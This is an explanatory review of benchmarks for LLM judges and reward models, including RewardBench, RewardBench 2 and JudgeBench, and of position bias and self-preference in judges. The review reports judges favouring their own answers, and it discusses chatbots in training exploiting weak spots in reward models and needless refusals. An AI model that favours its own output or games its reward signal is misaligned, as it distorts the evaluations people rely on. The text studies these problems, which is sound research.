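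GPT-4 was right on 93.5 per cent of the ordinary pairs but only 73.1 per cent of the misleading ones. Adding general rules to the prompt, such as prioritising whether an answer follows the instruction, raised accuracy on the misleading pairs to 80.8 per cent. Having GPT-4 also write its own criteria and answer before judging raised it to 82.8 per cent. When Zeng and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning to the rules alone, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 76.6 per cent, although such reasoning had helped a lot with maths.

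In another test, GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, with reasoning, and reconciled any conflict. Its verdicts then matched across the two orders 96.8 per cent of the time, but its accuracy was 80.3 per cent. It therefore picked the wrong answer in both orders for about 18 per cent of pairs, so a judge that passes a consistency test can still be wrong quite often.

Expert annotators agreed with each other on 94 per cent of LLMBar pairs, compared with 81 per cent on MT-Bench when ties are excluded, so LLMBar's labels are clearer. Zeng and colleagues report a larger gap because they use the MT-Bench figure that includes ties, which is 63 per cent.

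### How RewardBench was built

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, combined LLMBar with pairs from other sources to make RewardBench. They designed it for reward models, but researchers also use it to test LLM judges. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. An appendix gives the total as 2,958, which must be a mistake, because the subsets add up to 2,985.

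| Section | Pairs | Chosen and rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A strong model's answer and a weaker model's, from AlpacaEval (290); an answer that GPT-4 scored 9 or 10 and one it scored 1 to 5, from MT-Bench (68) |
| Chat Hard | 456 | All LLMBar pairs (419); an MT-Bench answer that GPT-4 scored 7 or 8 and one it scored 5 or 6 (37) |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal or other harmless reply and a harmful one (490); a helpful answer and a needless refusal (250) |
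| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code and code with a bug (984); a human-written maths solution and a model's wrong one (447) |

Lambert and colleagues checked the chat pairs by hand and dropped those that were mislabelled or had errors in both answers. This removed about 10 per cent of the MT-Bench material.

A reward model gets a pair right if the chosen answer scores higher. The score for each section is the percentage of pairs it gets right, except that in Reasoning maths and code count equally. The overall score also includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, at half weight. It consists of older test sets, mostly human preferences about chatbot answers, forum posts and summaries:

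$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}$$

The best open model in the 2024 results was ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 96.9, 76.8, 92.2, 97.3 and 74.3 on the five sections, for an overall score of 89.0. Without the last section, Prior Sets, its overall score would have been 90.8. Two published RewardBench scores are therefore comparable only if both include Prior Sets or both leave them out. The original ranking mixes the two kinds of score, because Prometheus, an LLM judge, has no result for Prior Sets and its 75.3 is an average of the other four sections.

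Averaging by section also gives some pairs much more weight than others. One Chat pair affects the overall score as much as five or six code pairs do, although nearly every good model gets the Chat pairs right.

### What the overall score hides

Starling-RM-34B scored 57.2 per cent on Chat Hard, slightly better than guessing, but its accuracy varied widely by type of pair. It was right on 91 per cent of LLMBar's ordinary pairs and 92 per cent of the hard MT-Bench pairs, but on only 31 per cent of the Neighbor pairs, in which the worse answer is a well-written response to a different question. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did better on the Neighbor pairs (84 per cent) than on the hard MT-Bench pairs (68 per cent). A developer who needs to catch off-topic answers would learn little from either model's Chat Hard average.

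The Safety score can be just as misleading. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score about 66 per cent, because a refusal is the better answer in roughly two-thirds of the pairs. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 76 per cent on Safety, but it preferred the needless refusal in more than half of the pairs where the request should have been answered. UltraRM-13B got 95 per cent of those pairs right, but only 18 per cent of the pairs about dangerous requests.

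RewardBench has also been criticized because GPT-4 helped produce its labels. Lambert and colleagues used GPT-4's scores to decide which MT-Bench answers to pair and which answer in each pair counted as better. Checking the pairs by hand removes clear mistakes, but it can't restore pairs that were left out because GPT-4 scored two answers equally when people would not have. In the hard MT-Bench subset, most pairs differed in style, and the researchers kept GPT-4's ranking if they could see a reason for it. GPT-4 also helped write many LLMBar pairs. Its involvement is consistent with the suspicion in HelpSteer2 that a reward model trained partly on GPT-4's verdicts had an advantage on some RewardBench subsets.

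In the maths pairs, every chosen solution is a human-written reference and every rejected one comes from a model, so a reward model could get them all right by recognizing the style of the references, without checking the maths. The code pairs are a better test in this respect because the two versions often differ by only one or two tokens.

RewardBench has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best models. In 2024, the top ten open models all scored above 96 per cent on Chat. In the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, the best judge had a kappa of 0.90 on RewardBench, which corresponds to about 95 per cent accuracy. With so few errors left, some of the differences between top judges may come from wrong or debatable labels.

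### RewardBench 2: one correct answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the old prompts with 1,865 new ones. About 70 per cent are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier test had used. In five of the six subsets, the judge has to pick the one acceptable answer out of four, so guessing is right 25 per cent of the time. The table includes results for the best reward model in the study, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge.

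| Subset | Prompts | Basis for the labels | Skywork | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program that checks a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 183 | The most common answer from several models, then a check by hand | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o with detailed criteria, then a check by hand | 96.7 | 88.1 |
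| Focus | 495 | Rejected answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | A check by hand | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | | | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The average gives every subset equal weight. Skywork leads mainly because of the Focus subset, which uses LLMBar's idea of answers to the wrong question. Gemini would have been the better choice for grading maths, where it scored 12 points higher than Skywork despite its lower average.

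Ties covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.2 and "brown" 3.9. The order is right, but the gap between "red" and "green" is 0.8, while the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.3. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward switching from "green" to "red" more than switching from "brown" to "green".

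The Factuality labels depend on LLM judges, as some of the labels in the first RewardBench did. GPT-4o sorted answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate answer in each set of four, and Malik and colleagues discarded the roughly 30 per cent of cases on which the two models disagreed. Claude had therefore picked the labelled answer in every remaining case, yet it scored only 73.3 per cent on Factuality when they later tested it as an ordinary judge. Ties in its ratings may have lowered its score. Another likely reason is that a judge looking for the best answer overall weighs other qualities against accuracy, and so misses errors that it finds when asked about accuracy directly.

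### Why the scores fell by 20 points

Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Malik and colleagues present this as evidence that the new benchmark is harder. Much of the drop, and perhaps all of it, could come from having four answers instead of two. Suppose a judge prefers the correct answer to any single incorrect one 90 per cent of the time. If its errors are independent, the correct answer beats all three rivals with probability

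$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

so a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time on pairs is right about 73 per cent of the time on sets of four, even if the answers are no harder to tell apart.

In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because all three comparisons involve the same correct answer. If the judge underrates that answer, it may rank several rivals above it at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer questions. If each score varies around the answer's true quality in a bell curve of the same width, a judge that is right on 90 per cent of pairs will be right on about 78 per cent of sets of four.

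Three of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained scored 88.9, 88.6 and 89.3 per cent on RewardBench. If errors were independent, these scores would imply 70 to 71 per cent on sets of four answers. The models scored 72.6, 72.1 and 69.5 per cent on RewardBench 2. The comparison is rough, since the subsets and weights differ and the Ties subset has its own scoring rule. But it suggests that RewardBench 2's questions are at most a little harder for these models than RewardBench's. Using four answers is still useful because it spreads the scores of good models further apart.

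The new prompts also help because some developers may have tuned their models to do well on the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the two benchmarks were closely correlated among the reward models they trained themselves, but less closely among models from other developers.

### JudgeBench: right and wrong answers from the same model

If a strong model wrote the correct answer and a weak model wrote the incorrect one, a judge can often guess which is correct from the style. To prevent this, JudgeBench took both answers from the same model. GPT-4o answered difficult questions several times, and JudgeBench kept the questions that GPT-4o sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The reasoning was that a model that can't reliably solve a problem will also have trouble telling its correct solutions from its incorrect ones.

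This produced 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding. The questions came from existing tests whose answers a program can check. Such programs sometimes reject a correct answer because of its formatting, which would let a judge succeed by spotting the odd format. The researchers therefore also checked the answers with GPT-4o-mini and left out those on which it disagreed with the program.

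On JudgeBench, LLM judges see each pair in both orders and get credit only if they pick the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. *JudgeBench* reports that GPT-4o and many other strong models did only slightly better than random guessing, but the score expected from guessing depends on the type of judge. An LLM judge that tossed a coin for each order would pass only 25 per cent of pairs, and one that always picked the first answer would pass none, so a judge that scores a little over 50 per cent is doing more than guessing. Order doesn't affect reward models, so for them guessing would score 50 per cent. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a survey, puts the reward models tested on JudgeBench at 59 to 64 per cent.

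Because GPT-4o wrote the answers in JudgeBench, the questions are difficult for GPT-4o in particular, and the benchmark may be unfairly hard for it. A low JudgeBench score therefore does not show that GPT-4o is a worse judge in general than a model for which different questions are difficult.

A judge that matches human voters well can still do badly on JudgeBench, as Llama 3.3 70B did. Someone could reasonably choose that model to judge travel posts but not proofs.

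### Does a better score lead to a better chatbot?

Developers use reward models in two main ways. In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes several answers and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. In training, developers use the scores to adjust the chatbot. A reward model's RewardBench 2 score is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-N selection but a poor predictor of its performance in training.

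Malik and colleagues tested best-of-N selection with 113 reward models. A small chatbot, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of skills such as maths, coding and factual recall. Each reward model selected the answer it scored highest for each question, and the researchers graded only those answers. The reward models' average results across the tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. The Factuality subset predicted results best. The correlation may not hold for stronger chatbots. When the researchers tried some, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference.

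The training experiment used 17 reward models with PPO, a method in which the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the chatbot's weights change to make high-scoring answers more likely. The chatbot was again Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The table shows six of the reward models, which used preference data from two collections, Tulu and Skywork.

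| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Chatbot after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

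The reward model with the highest benchmark score was the best at picking answers but almost useless for training. A very low score did predict bad results. But among reward models that came from the chatbot's own family and had trained on similar prompts, those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 69 on RewardBench 2 produced almost the same chatbot.

Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between the reward model and the chatbot. Results were worst when the two came from different model families, and also fell when the reward model had trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The failures occurred even with Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which descend from the same base model. The researchers found the same pattern with the first RewardBench and other benchmarks, including RM-Bench. They advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training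 recipe to their own chatbot instead of using the finished reward model.

Frick and colleagues had earlier used human votes to test the link to training. They chose nine reward models, mostly high scorers on RewardBench, and had each one score 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer with another chosen at random. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each reward model's pairs using DPO, a method that trains a model directly on chosen and rejected answers. Over six days, Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which and cast 12,190 votes.

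The best chatbot had an Arena score of 1216 and the worst had 1172, while the original Llama model had 1178. On Arena's scale, a gap of 44 points means the best would beat the worst about 56 per cent of the time. Four of the nine reward models led to clear improvements. Another four left the chatbot below its starting score, but by less than the margin of error. Frick and colleagues report that, among these top reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with a worse chatbot.

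This negative correlation is weak evidence that a high RewardBench score does harm, because with only nine models, chance could easily produce a correlation as far from zero as 0.6 even if there were no relation. The correlation is better evidence that RewardBench couldn't separate good reward models from one another, which fits the flat results Malik and colleagues found with a different training method.

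A mismatch between families doesn't explain the order of the nine. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the chatbot, didn't improve it (1176), while one from the unrelated InternLM2 family did (1204). The preference data may matter more. Neither Skywork reward model improved the chatbot, and in the PPO experiments the reward models trained only on Skywork data also did worse than others from the same family. Skywork's developers selected this data from existing collections to score well on benchmarks. This evidence is only suggestive, since adding Skywork data to Tulu data did no harm in the PPO experiments.

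### Which benchmark predicts training best?

Frick and colleagues compared many possible predictors of the Arena results. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 to the trained chatbots' scores. Accuracy on pairs with a known correct answer was a weaker predictor. Agreement between a reward model's ranking of 20 chatbots and the human ranking predicted almost nothing. This last result is plausible because training uses the reward model to choose between answers to the same prompt, and a reward model can rank chatbots well overall while choosing badly between similar answers.

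Human votes are not necessarily a better test than correct answers. The benchmark's votes and the votes on the trained chatbots both came from Chatbot Arena, so the two sets of voters probably shared many preferences. When the researchers adjusted the Arena scores for style, human preference accuracy became slightly less predictive, while the results for correctness didn't change. Correctness might be the better predictor for a developer who wants a chatbot that is right more often rather than one that wins more votes.

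The 0.77 is also uncertain, because with only nine models the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also picked the best of many combinations of measures and types of prompt, which tends to inflate the result. They found a slightly higher correlation, 0.80, when they used each reward model's score on the types of prompt where it did worst instead of its average score. They suggest that a chatbot in training can exploit any weak area in a reward model, which would make the model's worst scores more informative than its average.

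### Choosing a judge by its score

A judge's score on the subset closest to the intended task is more useful than its average score. For judging coding answers, that is the score on coding pairs, preferably ones in which the same model wrote both answers. The prompt also affects the score, as the 23-point difference for Claude 3.5 on maths shows, so a published score applies to a model with a particular prompt. Most of the RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench results discussed here are for models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better.

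A high score is a good reason to trust a judge to find errors like those in the benchmark, and a low score is a good reason to reject it. But every question in these benchmarks has at least one good answer and one bad one, and real chatbots often don't give a judge such a pair. Suppose chatbot X answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and chatbot Y 75 per cent, independently of each other. Then only X is correct on 20 per cent of questions, and only Y on 15 per cent. On the other 65 per cent, both are correct or both are wrong, so the judge has to decide on other grounds.

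If the judge is right on 90 per cent of the questions where only one chatbot is correct, it picks X on 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 19.5 per cent of all questions. If Y's style leads the judge to pick Y on 60 per cent of the remaining questions, it picks X on another 26 per cent of all questions. In total, X wins 45.5 per cent of the comparisons and loses to a less accurate chatbot, although the judge is 90 per cent accurate by the benchmark's standard. Users may want this result if they also prefer Y's style. To find out, the developer needs human votes on pairs of equally correct answers, which benchmarks of this kind leave out.

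## Position bias and self-preference

A judge may pick an answer because it came first, or because the judge itself wrote it. Position bias is easy to detect without human labels by swapping the order of the two answers and checking whether the judge's choice changes. Self-preference has no equally simple test, because the judge's own answers may actually be better.

### The order-swap test

The judge compares each pair twice, reading answer X first in one call and answer Y first in the other. If it picks the same answer both times, the verdict is consistent. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change of choice a position flip. Some flips favour the answer read first and others favour the answer read second, so the two kinds are worth counting separately. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) lists position consistency, which measures how often the judge keeps its choice, and preference fairness,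 which measures how far it favours one position.

A flip can come from chance rather than bias. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would flip on half of all pairs without favouring either position. Real judges are noisy too. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini changed 8 per cent of its verdicts at temperature 1, a setting that makes a model's output more random.

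Bias shows up as an imbalance between the two kinds of flip. Suppose a judge picks the first answer in both orders on a share $f$ of pairs, and the second answer in both orders on a share $s$. Leaving ties aside,

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f - s}{2}$$

Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance of this probability from one half. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. If $f$ and $s$ are both 20 per cent, the measure is zero, although the judge contradicted itself on 40 per cent of pairs.

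### Results from 2023

Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 twice on each of MT-Bench's 80 opening questions and asked three judges to compare the two answers. This is a hard test because the answers were so similar that people sometimes couldn't tell which was better. They also tried adding three examples of good verdicts to the prompt.

| Judge | Prompt | Consistent | Favoured first | Favoured second |
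|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Standard | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | With examples | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Standard | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | With examples | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| Claude-v1 | Standard | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | With examples | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |

The missing few per cent in some rows are verdicts in the wrong format.

Claude-v1's bias was partly a preference for the name "Assistant A", which the standard prompt always gave to the first answer. When the researchers renamed the assistants, its consistency rose to 56.2 per cent, and it now favoured the second answer more often than the first. Swapping the answers without changing the names can't separate a preference for a position from a preference for a label.

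Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86 per cent on mathematics and coding, 42 per cent on writing and 36 per cent on humanities questions. Zheng and colleagues note that judges were confident on mathematics questions even when they were wrong, so their high consistency there isn't a sign of skill.

The difference in quality between the answers mattered just as much. GPT-4 was consistent on 67.5 per cent of pairs from the closely matched GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and on 98.8 per cent of pairs from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B.

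### An order term in the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model can describe this pattern with one extra number, $b$, for the advantage of being shown first. The log-odds that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ become

$$s_i - s_j + b \ \text{ if } i \text{ is first}, \qquad s_i - s_j - b \ \text{ if } i \text{ is second}$$

A negative $b$ means that the judge favours the second answer.

Suppose answer X scores 0.4 higher than answer Y and the order term $b$ is 0.8. When X is first, the log-odds of X winning are 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and X wins 77 per cent of the time. When X is second, they are 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and X wins 40 per cent of the time. Without the order term, X would win 60 per cent of the time. A developer who always put X second would conclude that Y was better.

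The same $b$ has less effect when the answers' scores are further apart. If X scored 4 points higher than Y, it would win 99 per cent of the time when shown first and 96 per cent when shown second. A judge can therefore have the same bias on every pair and still almost always pick the same answer in both orders when the pair is easy.

With both orders, an analyst can recover the two parts. Half the sum of the two log-odds is (1.2 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.4, the difference in scores. Half their difference is (1.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.8, the order term. With only the first order, the analyst sees 1.2 and can't tell whether X is much better or slightly better with some help from its position. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves this formally. Most judges return a verdict instead of a probability, so in practice analysts estimate $b$ from many swapped pairs.

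### What the remedies cost

Zheng and colleagues had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. This prevents order from deciding a winner in most cases, but it doubles the number of calls and can leave few comparisons with a winner. *WARP* (2026), a study of systems that retrieve text about public opinion, used the same rule with five judges. Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 46 per cent of comparisons, and DeepSeek v3.2 had ties on 63 or 71 per cent, depending on the setting. Some of these may be real ties, which the rule can't distinguish from verdicts that changed with the order.

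Dropping these ties also distorts the result. In the example above, if the two verdicts are independent, X wins both times on 31 per cent of pairs and loses both times on 14 per cent. The verdicts disagree on the other 55 per cent. Among the pairs with a clear winner, X wins 69 per cent, well above the order-free 60 per cent.

Averaging gives each answer half a point when the verdicts conflict. X then gets 58 per cent of the points, which slightly understates its lead. If the judge supplies probabilities, averaging the log-odds instead gives exactly 60 per cent.

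Putting the answers in random order has the same expected result as averaging but needs only one call per pair. X still wins 58 per cent of comparisons, but distinguishing this from an even split takes about a third more verdicts than it would for 60 per cent. Random order works well for ranking models over many comparisons but poorly for labelling individual preference pairs, because each verdict still depends on the order the judge saw.

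Adding examples to the prompt removed GPT-4's preference for the first answer, but shifted GPT-3.5's bias to the second. The examples also made each call four times as expensive without improving GPT-4's agreement with people. Judging each pair twice without examples, once in each order, would cost half as much.

Training can also make a judge more consistent. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-13B, a weak open model, on 20,000 Chatbot Arena votes, and its consistency rose from 15 to 65 per cent. Part of the gain came from better formatting, because 22.5 per cent of the model's results were unreadable before this training.

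Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias. When converted into comparisons, GPT-4's separate scores matched people's first-turn MT-Bench votes 85 per cent of the time excluding ties, the same rate as its pairwise verdicts. With ties included, the separate scores matched 60 per cent of the time and the pairwise verdicts 66 per cent. The separate scores also produced more ties.

*Will the Judge Flip?* tests whether the second call is necessary by training a simple classifier on the judge's activations during the first call to predict whether the verdict would flip. This requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

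These methods correct only for order. Xu and colleagues used five judges to find the best five of 30 answers, some of which were padded with empty elaboration. The judges found 61 per cent of the best answers with or without a majority vote across both orders, because they still preferred the padded ones.

### Position bias in newer judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested 12 judges on 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. They also measured how often a judge repeated its verdict when nothing had changed, to separate position bias from noise. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that the bias isn't due to chance and differs widely between judges and tasks. The bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text, much as the model with an order term would predict.

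Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, sort 12 biases into four groups: superficial quality, such as length or a confident tone; context, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer; presentation, which contains only position bias; and cues about gender or race. They distinguish a bias, which is a systematic change in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, from an error, such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36 because the judge can't calculate it.

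To test for position bias, the paper used 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. Each judge saw the better answer first, then saw the same pair in the opposite order. The paper reports how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong after the swap. The last column of the table multiplies the paper's figures to show how often a judge was right in both orders.

| Judge | Right when the better answer is first | Share of these that became wrong | Right in both orders |
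|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.4% | 45.8% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.0% | 52.8% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.6% | 9.6% | 72% |
| o4-mini | 79.6% | 9.1% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.4% | 7.9% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 67.6% | 25.4% | 50% |

When the better answer always comes first, the small model Qwen3-8B seems more accurate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet only because it prefers first answers. Any test with a fixed answer order can mislead in this way. The measure also understates bias toward second answers, because a judge with that bias gets few pairs right in the original order, and its verdicts on those pairs rarely change after the swap.

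Stronger judges tend to flip their verdicts less often when the order of the answers is swapped, but they still do it. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the flip rate on LLMBar was 32.0 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and between 11.7 and 14.7 per cent for several MiniMax models. Across eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and flip rate was −0.957. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a judge that must pick a winner is right in only one of the two orders when it flips. A judge that flips on 32 per cent of pairs therefore can't average more than 84 per cent accuracy over both orders.

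Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for 21 judges. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, where one position won about 69 per cent of the verdicts. The researchers had predicted that three reasoning models would stay below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. GPT-5.4-mini had less bias than the larger GPT-5.4, so a developer can't assume that the more expensive model is less biased.

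Xu and colleagues modeled the effect of answer order on 15 judges. They built the answers being judged from true and false statements, which let them control quality exactly, and they required the judges to pick a winner every time. The table compares five judges that both studies tested.

| Judge | Order term $b$ (Xu) | Chance that the first of two equal answers wins | Distance from 50% on MT-Bench (Norman) |
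|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +1.42 | 81% | 1.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | +1.18 | 76% | 5.3 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 51% | 4.1 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.31 | 42% | 0.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | 30% | 4.7 points |

Sonnet 4.6 has almost no position bias in one study and a large order term in the other, probably because the order term describes a choice between two equal answers, while the MT-Bench figure is an average that includes many easy pairs. The bias did little damage in the study by Xu and colleagues, who collected verdicts in both orders. Sonnet 4.6 still found all five of the best answers in each of the three sets it judged.

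The direction of a model's position bias can change between tests and prompts. GPT-4o-mini favoured second answers in the tests by Xu and colleagues, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study of 29 questions, it preferred the first answer on 21. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct favoured first answers in a swap test by Zhou and colleagues. But when they left the better answer first and put "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the two, the model switched to the worse second answer on 33.7 per cent of the pairs it had judged correctly. Developers therefore need to run the swap test with the prompt they will use, and repeat it when the prompt changes.

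### A consistent judge can still be wrong

If a judge's verdict flips when the two answers are swapped, at least one of the verdicts was wrong, unless the answers are equally good. A consistent verdict proves much less, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders, as GPT-4 did on LLMBar.

Repeating the same call is an even weaker test, because a judge that gave every answer 50 out of 100 would repeat itself perfectly. Repeatability also depends on temperature. According to earlier research that Norman and colleagues cite, judges return the same verdict more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent of the time at temperature 1. In their own tests, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had repeat reliability above 0.95 but also the strongest position bias of any judges, so they reliably repeated verdicts that depended on the order of the answers.

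In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) compared repeated scores from two small judges with human ratings. Nine people rated 300 answers from 0 to 100, and each judge scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human rating | 0.275 | 0.340 |
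| Average size of error | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overrating | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would remove the average overrating, but it wouldn't improve the correlation. The judge also ranked the answers differently from people, and its ranking was nearly the same each time.

Disagreement among people can't explain this result, because the raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. That is much higher than the agreement among HelpSteer2's annotators, and the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is far weaker than any current chatbot. The exact correlations may therefore not carry over to other material, but the study does show that a judge can be highly repeatable and still agree poorly with people.

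### Why self-preference is harder to measure

Suppose a judge prefers its own answers to a rival's in 70 per cent of comparisons. It may be biased, or its answers may be better. We can't find out which by swapping the order of the answers, because that doesn't change who wrote them. We need an outside standard, such as human votes or an answer key.

If a judge prefers its own answers 70 per cent of the time and people prefer them only 60 per cent of the time, the 10-point gap suggests self-preference. The gap could also arise because the judge detects small differences more reliably than people do, which would give any better model a larger lead, including the judge itself. To rule this out, an analyst can check whether the judge also gives other strong models larger leads than people do, and whether other judges give this judge's answers the same advantage.

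In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates that AI judges and people gave to models. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 per cent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 per cent higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that their data were too limited, and the differences too small, to show whether the judges were biased towards themselves.

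Elangovan and colleagues re-examined MT-Bench comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 that are more suggestive of self-preference, though there are few of them. GPT-4 favoured its own answers far more often than people did, and another judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, did not show this preference for GPT-4's answers.

Two judges can also be used to check each other without human labels. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students. Five judges then scored the models' answers. For each judge that might favour a model from its own family, the researchers compared the gap between its scores for the two models with the gap between a control judge's scores. Both judges scored the same answers, so any real difference in quality should affect both gaps. The researchers used a similar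 check for judges from the family of Claude Sonnet 5, which had written the training data.

No judge met DeShong and colleagues' criterion for bias. This is weak evidence that none was biased, because the criterion requires a clear statistical difference. Even a clear difference would show only that the judges disagree, since the control could be the biased one. DeShong and colleagues also warn that judges may agree on a wrong answer because they share a bias. The researchers plan to have experts grade the answers, but have not yet done so.

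### Recognition, familiarity and labels

DeShong and colleagues summarize earlier research on why judges favour their own answers. It found that judges recognize their own text and favour it, and that this preference is linked to how familiar a text is to the judge, not only to whether the judge's own model family wrote it.

If a judge favours its own answers because it recognises them, using a judge from another company should remove the problem. But if the cause is familiarity, that judge might still favour the answers, because models trained on similar data write in similar ways. Human-written text can also be familiar to a judge, for example if it uses stock phrases or a common essay structure.

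A third possibility is that judges react to what they are told about the author. This is easier to test, because a researcher can change the label without changing the text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) put different author labels in the filenames of 90 texts. On average, the judges slightly preferred texts labelled as human work to the same texts labelled as a language model's, and texts without an informative label often did worse than either. The effect of a label varied with the context, often by more than this average preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) studies labels that mark an answer as the judge's own or another model's and, according to its title, finds bias in both directions.

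Removing names and other metadata before judging takes little effort and should prevent most of this effect. It doesn't hide the author's style, though. *Same Text, Different Filename* mentions favourite words and sentence rhythm as clues that are harder to remove.

### When comparisons can reveal a bias

It is tempting to treat self-preference like position bias and add another term to the Bradley-Terry model. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the judge's own family wrote answer $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c$ be the advantage this gives it:

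$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = (s_i - s_j) + c\,(x_i - x_j) \pm b$$

Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can determine $b$ but not $c$. Adding any number $\delta$ to the score of every answer with $x_i = 1$ and subtracting it from $c$ doesn't change the verdicts the model predicts, because the two changes cancel in every comparison.

In the 70 per cent example, the log-odds in favour of the judge's own answer are 0.85. That could reflect a quality difference of 0.85 and no bias, or equal quality and a bias of 0.85. The judge's answer could also be worse by 0.4, with a bias of 1.25. More comparisons would make the 0.85 estimate more precise but wouldn't separate quality from bias. The order term can be separated from quality because the same answer can be shown first in one call and second in the next, whereas its author is fixed.

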